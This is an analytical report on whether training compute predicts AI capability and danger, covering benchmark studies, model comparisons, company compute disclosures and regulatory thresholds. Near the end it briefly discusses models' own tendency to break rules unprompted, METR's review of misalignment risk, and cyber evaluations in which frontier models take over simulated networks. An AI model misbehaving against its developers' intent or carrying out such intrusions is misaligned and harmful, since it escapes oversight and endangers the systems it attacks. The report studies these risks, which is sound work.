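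Researchers tested 56 pretrained models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At the same compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank to half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

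Two further experiments support their explanation. When they fine-tuned only some of the older models, those models gained an advantage over the rest of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, similar to the advantage of the newer models. Fine-tuning the rest as well removed it. In the second experiment, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC and HellaSwag, two tests usually scored by the probability a model assigns to each answer, but a large advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice, with the options listed. The newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general, rather than having memorised these ones.

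All four tests were part of the leaderboard that Hooker used, so some of the doubling in the best small models' scores probably reflects preparation for the tests. Once the models were equally prepared, compute predicted scores better. A formula based on compute and on whether a model came before or after November 2023 explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores, up from 94%, and 96% in GSM8K scores, up from 90%. The date no longer made any difference, so compute accounted for nearly all of the explained variation. However, the models spanned about four orders of magnitude in compute, and any correlation looks strong over such a range.

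*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) objects that the adjustment's result depends on the data chosen for fine-tuning. On reasoning tasks, the same pretrained model can score quite differently after training on different datasets. The data used for MMLU are mainly reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. The paper proposes an alternative that uses RL and needs no separate training set.

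Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably does more than familiarize a model with a format, and may teach it some mathematics. If so, the newer models really were better, and the older ones caught up because the researchers taught them the same mathematics.

Catching up took little compute. The researchers made three passes over about 200 million tokens of mathematics data. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.03% of what Meta used to pretrain the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. This supports the critics in one respect, since an old model's abilities can jump after a tiny amount of extra training that hardly changes its total compute.

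### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case of a model outperforming one trained with much more compute. It took less than a tenth as much compute to train as Llama 3.1 405B. It has more parameters in total, 671 billion, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

In DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1% on MMLU and 61.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after pretraining, while Llama scored 84.4% and 49.0%. V3 had this lead before DeepSeek improved it by distillation from one of its reasoning models. Preparation for the tests may explain part of the lead in mathematics, since DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its data. It is less likely to explain the overall result, because Meta also chose its data partly by test scores.

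The models came out five months apart, and their compute differs by a factor of 11.5. Five months of progress would explain a factor of 2.1 at a rate of sixfold a year, and only 3.5 even at 20-fold a year. Most of the gap must come from differences between the two developers' methods, including DeepSeek's use of a mixture of experts, whereas Meta used every parameter for every token.

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency even within one company and period, so a gap of this size is not unusual. DeepSeek-V3 was also not the world's most capable model in December 2024, since OpenAI had already released o1. The case is therefore clear evidence on question 2 but has little bearing on question 3.

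### Small open models in 2026

In April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that the model beat the company's previous open flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on all the major coding tests, with about a fifteenth of the parameters. It scored 77.2 to the larger model's 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing faults in real software, and 59.3 to 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests carrying out tasks by typing commands.

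The older model is a mixture of experts that uses only 17 billion parameters for each token. Pretraining it takes about 102 billion operations per token, while Qwen3.6-27B needs 162 billion. Qwen3.6-27B therefore used less pretraining compute only if Alibaba trained it on less than 63% as many tokens. That is possible, because Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5 on considerably more data than the generation before it, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 signals that China's open-weight AI race is far from slowing down*. But Alibaba gave no token counts when it announced Qwen3.6-27B. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, the smaller one used more compute, as Llama 3 8B did when it beat BLOOM.

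Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, came out in August and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages results from several tests. It was one point behind two much larger models from other companies, GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). A one-point difference means little, since The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* gives GLM-5.2 a score of 51, two points below the 53 that Willison's comparison implies.

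These parameter counts don't show how much compute each model used. If DeepSeek V4 Pro used 50 billion parameters for each token (a hypothetical figure), its pretraining would need less than twice as much compute per token as Qwen3.8-27B's, even though the model has 63 times as many parameters in total. Differences in the amount of training text and RL could then determine which model used more compute overall.

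Alibaba doesn't seem to have exaggerated Qwen3.8-27B's high scores. The model card from Qwen, the Alibaba team that makes the model, lists 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert questions from many fields, and 73.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists higher scores of 33.9% and 79.8%.

Qwen3.8-27B does much worse on newer and harder tests, with 15.3% on HLE-Diamond and 5.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. Harder tests lower every model's score, so the drop alone doesn't show that Alibaba had prepared the model for the older tests, though it may have. If the model fell well behind GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests released after all three, that would show it. Its overall score of 20 on version 5.0.2 of the index also can't be compared with the earlier 52, because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests.

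Part of the model's strength comes from compute it uses while answering, which training compute doesn't include. On the newer index, it scores 20 when it reasons at length and 10 when it answers directly. At its highest setting, it takes 28 minutes per task, compared with a median of 16 minutes for similar models.

Qwen also compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier in the year. Qwen3.8-27B is well ahead at operating a computer (84.3% to 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified). It is behind on HLE (30.8% to 40.0%) and slightly behind on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the science test GPQA Diamond. It appears to be 8 points ahead on SWE-bench Pro, another software test, but Qwen ran its own model on a corrected version and used Anthropic's published figure for Opus. These results fit the idea that small models can learn skills well but have less room for facts. Anthropic has not published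 Opus 4.6's training compute, so the comparison can't test the link with compute.

Comparing two of Alibaba's own models from the same month comes closer to answering question 1. Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, and The Decoder reports that it scored 56 on the index, 4 points more than Qwen3.8-27B. The larger model's lead is expected if the methods were similar, but it is small for a model with 89 times as many parameters. Alibaba may have used Qwen3.8-Max to train the smaller model, which would help explain why their scores are so close, but the model card doesn't mention distillation.

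The strongest open models that summer were still very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes as the largest and best open-weight model up to its release, scored 57.

### Which questions the cases answer

| Case | Against question 1? | Against question 2? | Against question 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B beats BLOOM | No | No, the winner used more compute | No |
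| Llama 3 8B rivals Falcon 180B | No | Yes, but mainly across years | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 beats Llama 3.1 405B | No | Yes, strongly | No |
| Qwen3.6-27B beats Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | No | Unknown, the winner may have used more compute | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B nearly matches GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | Unknown without token counts | No |

The answers for question 1 are all "no" because the two models in each pair were trained with different methods. A counterexample would be a developer that trained two models in the same way and got a worse one from the larger run. For question 3, a counterexample would be a model that led the whole field after using less compute than its rivals, and none of these smaller models led the field.

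Training compute can be a strong predictor of capability overall even if some smaller models beat larger ones. A set of 100 models contains 4,950 pairs. Even if the model with more compute were better in 90% of them, a critic could still cite 495 exceptions. The difference in compute within these pairs matters more than the fact that exceptions exist. Any compute threshold will face cases where a model beats a rival trained with slightly more compute, but DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B with a twelfth as much. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used only a third of it.

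## Whether the leading models are still those trained with the most compute

Until about 2024, the most capable language models were generally the ones trained with the most compute. That pattern broke in 2025, when OpenAI took the lead with GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than its predecessor. Outsiders can't tell whether the pattern has returned, because the leading developers keep secret how much compute they used to train their best models. However, the leading models do come from a few companies with enormous amounts of computing power, although the company with the most isn't always ahead.

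### Why the largest runs should matter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, defends compute thresholds as a guard against dangers that current models don't pose but future ones might, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. If new abilities appear first in the models trained with the most compute, a regulator can watch for them by testing only those models. The article concedes that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but maintains that the most capable models have consistently come from the largest training runs.

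The article also describes models as arriving in waves. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.0 and Llama 3.1 had roughly equal abilities and used similar amounts of compute. A regulator could set a threshold between one wave and the next, test every model above it, and raise the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

This plan can work even if the answer to question 3 is no. It fails only if the best model was trained with less compute than the threshold. If the three largest runs are all above the threshold and the third-largest produces the best model, the regulator still tests it.

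The largest training runs used to produce the leading models because the jumps in compute were so big. OpenAI used about 100 times as much compute for each new generation of GPT as for the one before. That is more than the 41-fold efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues found between a developer's least and most efficient models, so a company that made such a jump would usually lead even if its methods were worse than its rivals'.

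Rivals whose compute differs by a factor of two or three have no such margin. In the earlier example of frontier models, where compute had a spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude and efficiency 0.5, the model with more compute was better in 67% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the model trained with the most compute would be the best of five only about 40% of the time, compared with 20% if compute made no difference.

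### How fast the largest runs are growing

Defenders can point to rapid growth in the computing power behind AI. The table combines figures from two Epoch AI sources, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *AI scaling*, a page that collects its research on scaling.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 4-fold to 5-fold |
| Computing capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3-fold |
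| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |

The data-centre figure comes from a June 2026 finding that the record has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus 1 site in August 2024. Spending grows more slowly than the number of operations because chips get cheaper and more efficient. For example, OpenAI tripled the electrical capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold each year.

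If GPT-4 took roughly 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, growth of fourfold to fivefold a year would put the largest training runs of December 2026 at about 2 × 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate extends the trend beyond the available data, because Epoch AI has had little information about closed models since early 2025.

Forecasters also expected many more models to pass the fixed thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that, in April 2025, two publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and about thirty with more than 10^25. The following month, Epoch AI projected that there would be ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030.

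Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that the best models were no longer necessarily those trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the models that set new standards, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times its training compute. At fivefold annual growth, the compute used in the largest runs would have increased 56-fold over that period. Some developers did train much larger models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute but didn't clearly outperform rival companies' best models.

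Larger data centres don't necessarily lead to larger training runs. A company can use the extra chips for experiments, RL on smaller models, or serving customers. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that computing capacity was growing faster than the size of training runs, so companies could suddenly return to much larger ones.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large new model in its GPT series, in February 2025, and it disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

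Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same month. Anthropic said the model used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's illustrative figure for pretraining GPT-4.5 is about $200 million, and the true cost may have been higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A gap that small could come from the testing, because Anthropic tests its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures. But OpenAI's o1, which was already available, also scores higher than GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.5 did not lead even among OpenAI's models.

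GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Another hundredfold jump would have required about 10^27 FLOP, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This was because, from about September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made the stages after pretraining far more productive. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on those later stages. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a model that needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training can be matched with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training, cutting the total cost by almost 90%.

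OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and OpenAI needed a competitive product quickly.

GPT-5 is a counterexample to the claim that the leading models are those trained with the most compute. Epoch AI describes it as the new state of the art, yet outside estimates cited by Ho and colleagues suggest it used less compute than GPT-4.5 and about a fifth as much as xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 performed about as well, so GPT-5 may only have shared the lead. Even a tie would count against the claim, since Grok 4 used about five times as much compute.

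GPT-5 also poses a problem for Transformer's proposal to set a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to use. Someone who expected 10^27 FLOP might have chosen a threshold of 3 × 10^26, and the actual GPT-5 could easily have fallen below it. Transformer did acknowledge that models like o1 might weaken the link between training compute and capability, and suggested counting RL compute or also covering models with similar capabilities to those above the threshold.

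Epoch AI expected larger training runs to return, because compute for the stages after pretraining couldn't keep growing so fast. By one estimate, it was rising tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and any further increase would require a much larger total. Epoch therefore expected that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models in the GPT-6 series, but outsiders can't check the forecast without knowing how much compute OpenAI used to train them.

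### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including RL. Many used considerably less, and some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of capability. The disclosure appeared in a post by Kaplan, which also contains the company's loss curve, and in a statement by Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders of Anthropic.

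If the largest runs have followed Epoch AI's trend to at least 2 × 10^27 FLOP, these Claude models used a twentieth of that or less. They would also have advanced the frontier from below the thresholds in California and New York, so a plan to test only the largest runs would have missed them. GPT-5 is a reason to doubt that the best model is the largest, and the disclosure is a reason to doubt that the best model even has to be above 10^26 FLOP.

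Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better methods. According to 机器之心, he also thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also expects AI systems to do more of the research into better methods, so progress could speed up without much growth in training runs.

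Anthropic had given a different impression in early 2025. Its statement about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Willison records, said that future models would be much bigger. This encouraged the expectation that leading Claude models would soon exceed the American threshold of 10^26. The statement may still have been true, since a model could be several times larger than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and remain below that threshold.

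Anthropic has an interest in how people read these figures, because low compute makes its researchers look good, and McCandlish says the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. But publishing the figures also helps competitors, and Anthropic is using them to argue for a lower threshold that would cover more of its own models. Neither of these gives it an obvious reason to understate the totals.

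### What the disclosure leaves out

Anthropic gave no total for any individual model. "Most" refers to the number of models, and a company typically releases several small models for every large one. Anthropic's latest generation includes, from weakest to strongest, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. If only Fable 5.2 had used more than 10^26, three of the four would still be below it.

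The phrase about advancing the frontier rules out the reading that only the small models are below 10^26, but it doesn't identify the models that advanced the frontier. In the thread that backslashN started, Vladimir Nesov argues that Anthropic's wording is consistent with totals above 10^26 for the Mythos and Fable models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He thinks the statement more likely describes Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5. On that reading, all of Anthropic's strongest releases since June could have exceeded 10^26, including Fable 5 (169.9 on Anthropic's index), Opus 5.5 (177.4) and Fable 5.2 (179.4).

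Anthropic's statement also covers only released models. The loss curve includes three internal models, and the strongest of them, from November, scores 186.3. The gap between it and Fable 5.2 is larger than the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If the frontier means the most capable models, released or not, Anthropic's leading model is the November one, and Anthropic has not disclosed its training compute.

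Anthropic also did not say how much compute its rivals use, and McCandlish acknowledges that the company doesn't know. Question 3 is about rank, so the answer depends on those figures. Suppose a Claude model led the field after using 8 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have been the largest run if the best OpenAI and Google models used 5 × 10^25, but not if they used 10^27. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed threshold of 10^26, but only indirect evidence about whether the largest run produces the best model.

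It is also unclear exactly what Anthropic counted. Its figure includes RL, but none of the reports say whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts. The figure presumably excludes the compute used to train any larger model that a smaller one learned from, as the Commission's rules allow. Nesov speculates that Anthropic may have improved Opus 4.8 by distillation from Mythos 5. If so, a model below 10^26 may get some of its ability from a run above 10^26, and the largest run would matter more than the totals suggest.

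### How outsiders overestimated

Nesov's comment shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure he revised his assumptions, which give the following results with the rule C = 6ND:

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 650 billion | 450 billion |
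| Training tokens per parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Together, the two errors amount to a factor of four. The number of parameters affects training compute twice, because a larger model needs more operations per token and, at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, is trained on more tokens. Nesov had estimated the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins on running it. He had assumed that the chips reach 60% to 70% of their limits when serving users, and now thinks 40% may be closer. Using the chips less efficiently makes each token more expensive, so the same prices and margins imply a smaller model.

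David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has estimated that the leading models were trained with about 10^27 FLOP. That is at least ten times the upper limit Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models. Sacks's figure could still be right for the strongest models of several companies, but it can't describe the typical Claude model.

Nesov expects much larger runs. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January 2027, and he guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. He had previously expected 6 × 10^27.

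### Reactions to the disclosure

Some readers saw the disclosure mainly as bad news for international agreements. Several proposals would slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, which assumes that governments can safely let everyone share better training methods because they would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP to train, much smaller clusters become dangerous, and backslashN fears that this point is close or has already come. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

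Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since are three times as efficient. Matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. This reply is fair for now, but it won't be for long if efficiency keeps rising. At the sixfold annual rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the compute needed to match Fable 5 would fall from 10^26 to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP within a year.

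The idea that methods matter more than the size of the training run predates Anthropic's post. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who preferred OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss over limits on compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from using more of it.

### Training runs are a small part of research

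Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research and development. 机器之心 explains that companies need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL, but that the total for a single run no longer determines how capable a model can be.

The companies have enough computing power to make this plausible. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. At 30% utilisation and the H100's standard speed of 989 trillion operations per second, these chips would perform about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP a day. OpenAI could therefore complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over two days using every chip. Anthropic, with roughly 1.2 million equivalents, would need a little over three. In practice a run uses a fraction of the chips for much longer, but a shortage of chips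 would not have prevented either company from exceeding 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025.

Most of the rest goes on serving customers and on research. OpenAI used more compute for experiments than for serving users in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose by about 80% in 2025, to $9 billion. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. By that measure, the better model took more compute. This difference would not show up under a law that counts only the computation for a given model.

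Experiments may need large amounts of compute because the advantage of some methods, such as the Transformer, grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts improves efficiency by only 10% at 10^20 FLOP but fourfold at 10^25. A company that tested it only on small models might discard it. A test at 10^25 FLOP would take the equivalent of about five hours on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A company with 10,000 H100s would need 39 days.

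AI systems that do research make it even harder to compare models by training compute. When an AI agent proposes and tests a better training method, the compute used to run the agent doesn't count toward the training total of the model it runs on or, under most definitions, of the model it helps improve. It does count toward the company's total. If McCandlish is right that AI will do a growing share of this work, company totals will become more informative about future progress and single-run totals less so.

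### Do the companies with the most compute lead?

Another version of the defence of compute as a predictor is that the best models come from the developers with the most computing power. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute at the end of 2025 allow a rough test, though they include compute for serving customers as well as for research.

| Developer | Millions of H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Main basis for the estimate |
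|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 | A guess at its share of Google's chips |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | About 1.2 | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta's frontier AI division | Roughly 1 | A guess at its share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | Its data centres in Memphis and smaller sources |

The estimates are uncertain. For OpenAI, the 90% range is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, and a separate calculation from its spending gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure relies on a document that a rival wrote for its own investors. It implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which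 Amazon and Google designed.

The claim holds loosely, in that the leading models still come from companies among the five with the most compute. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's models came to dominate the top of the ECI after reasoning models appeared in 2024, and Anthropic's have since replaced them. Companies with much less compute, such as DeepSeek, have made impressive models but haven't taken the overall lead.

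The leading models are not strictly those trained with the most compute, because companies' ranking by compute doesn't match their ranking by capability. Anthropic moved ahead of OpenAI although it had less compute at the end of 2025 and spent less on it throughout that year. Google DeepMind may have had the most compute, yet Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that it was behind both companies in coding by AI agents. Meta had a great deal of compute but was still trying to catch up.

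The strict version still fails when the compute for serving customers is excluded. OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute for all purposes, and Epoch AI says that most of this went on research and training, so Anthropic spent between $3.4 billion and $6.8 billion on research compute. OpenAI therefore spent at least 1.3 times as much as Anthropic on research compute, and perhaps more than twice as much. The gap in computing operations is smaller than the gap in dollars because Anthropic's chips are cheaper.

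The ranking of the two companies matches their growth in computing power better than their total computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Anthropic's computing power grew nearly sixfold during 2025, from 209,000 H100 equivalents, while OpenAI's grew about four and a half times, from 384,000. nostalgebraist dates the acceleration in Anthropic's models to late 2025, after much of this growth. But two companies over one year is very little evidence, and the estimates are uncertain enough that OpenAI's computing power may have grown faster than Anthropic's.

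Success also brings in money for compute, which makes the link between compute and capability harder to interpret. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Its spending on compute then reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second, and Epoch AI puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third. It also rented an entire data centre from its competitor xAI. Some of Anthropic's present compute is therefore a result of its lead. This matters to a regulator who wants early warning, because a company could reach the frontier first and buy most of its chips afterwards. It doesn't matter to one who only wants to know which companies to watch, since the leaders end up with a lot of compute either way.

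### The data that would decide it

A proper test of question 3 needs the training compute of every model that led the field at its release, and of the largest runs that did not lead. Totals for famous models alone would miss runs like Llama 4 Behemoth, which used a lot of compute without producing a leading model. Developers would have to count compute the same way, including RL and synthetic data, and report any larger teacher model separately. They would also have to include internal models, because the best existing model may be one of them.

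With those figures, a researcher could check how often the largest run produced the best model. Over twelve quarters with five competitors, chance alone would produce an average of 2.4 matches. Ten matches would strongly support the defence, but four or five would be about the number expected under the illustrative 40%. The test would be weaker if leads lasted for several quarters, since a single successful model could then account for several matches.

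Testing the claim about companies requires different data, namely the number of operations each developer devotes to research each quarter, excluding those used to serve customers. A researcher could then see whether growth in research compute comes before or after gains in capability. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and provides a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so that they can monitor such figures. One company's numbers can show how its own use of compute changes over time, but comparing it with its rivals requires the same numbers from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

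## Whether compute indicates danger

Training compute gives some indication of whether a general-purpose model has dangerous skills, but not of how dangerous the model is overall. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable in general, which makes them more likely to have dangerous skills. Whether those skills lead to harm depends mostly on other things, such as who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and how often it breaks rules without anyone asking it to. Compute is a poor guide to all of these. Compute is also misleading for specialised models, which can become skilled in a dangerous field with far less of it.

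### From skill to harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Some industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million.

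An equivalent rule for AI might limit how much a model may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Nobody can yet estimate that increase reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on tests of capability, which is easier to measure than risk and a better proxy for risk than compute is. They call training compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and, like Heim and Koessler, would use it only as an initial filter.

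To decide which capabilities are too dangerous, a company needs a risk model, which maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm. A very simple one is

expected harmful events = n × a × b × s

Here n is the number of times people use the model, and a is the share of uses in which a person, or the model itself, attempts something harmful. The safeguards fail to block a share b of those attempts, and a share s of the unblocked attempts succeed. Only s depends directly on the model's skill. The expected harm is the product of these four numbers and the average severity.

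Suppose people use each of two models ten million times a year, and one use in 100,000 is a harmful attempt, or 100 attempts per model. Without safeguards, half of the attempts would succeed with the stronger model and a tenth with the weaker one. Only the stronger model has safeguards, and they block 99% of attempts. On average, the stronger model would then produce 0.5 harmful events a year and the weaker one 10. In practice the gap could be wider, because criminals would choose the model without safeguards.

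| Factor | What it mostly depends on | Does training compute indicate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous skill | General ability and training data | Partly, among general-purpose models |
| Access | Whether the developer publishes the weights | No |
| Human intent | The people who have access | No |
| The model's own tendency to misbehave | How the developer trained it | Not reliably |
| Safeguards | The developer's choices and effort | No |
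| Scale of use | Price, quality and availability | Weakly, since capable models attract users |

### Dangerous skills tend to come with general ability

Finding a flaw in software takes much the same knowledge as fixing one, so a model that gets better at programming will usually get better at hacking too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) collects evidence on this from several tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that two frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network. It estimates that the same attacks would take human experts several working days. Irregular, which tests the cyber skills of AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and mobile devices.

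Models behind the frontier also lag in hacking. The institute and Irregular rated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in cyber skills. Anthropic had released both Claude models four to seven months earlier.

But dangerous skills don't always improve at the same rate as other capabilities. Epoch AI combined tests of hacking ability into a Cyber ECI, built like its general index, and found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol scored far above the trend of earlier models. A regulator who had extended that trend would have underestimated both models' hacking ability. Epoch AI plots these scores against release date, so they don't show whether a jump in compute was responsible.

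Compute should predict a particular dangerous skill less well than it predicts general capability, because the link to the skill has an extra step. If compute affects the skill only through general capability, and both relationships are linear, the shares of variance explained multiply. In the earlier invented example, compute explained 90% of the variance in general capability across all models and 26% among frontier models. If general capability explains 64% of the variance in cyber skill, compute would explain 58% of the variance in cyber skill across all models and 17% among frontier models.

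METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report gives a different reason to watch capability. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this is right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is correct, the main protection will disappear as models improve, whatever happens to the safeguards and training.

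METR's review is expert judgment rather than measurement. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review is also relevant to compute only because compute affects capability, and Anthropic reached its present level of capability with less compute than most outsiders had assumed.

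### Biology models

Executive Order 14110, the 2023 US order, also set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. A biology model can reach a given level of skill in biology with far less compute than a general model, because most of a general model's compute goes to other subjects.

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released a model of this kind, Evo 2, in February 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and Arc trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The rule C = 6ND gives a training compute of about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 22 times the order's threshold for biology models, but about a fifth of the European threshold and 2% of the general American one.

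President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out. The remaining thresholds would not apply to a pure biology model of any size, because Europe's covers only general-purpose models, and California and New York share a definition that covers only broadly capable ones.

Training data matters at least as much as compute in determining how dangerous a biological model is. As a precaution, Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, and the model predicts such sequences poorly. A developer that included those genomes could produce a more dangerous model with the same amount of compute.

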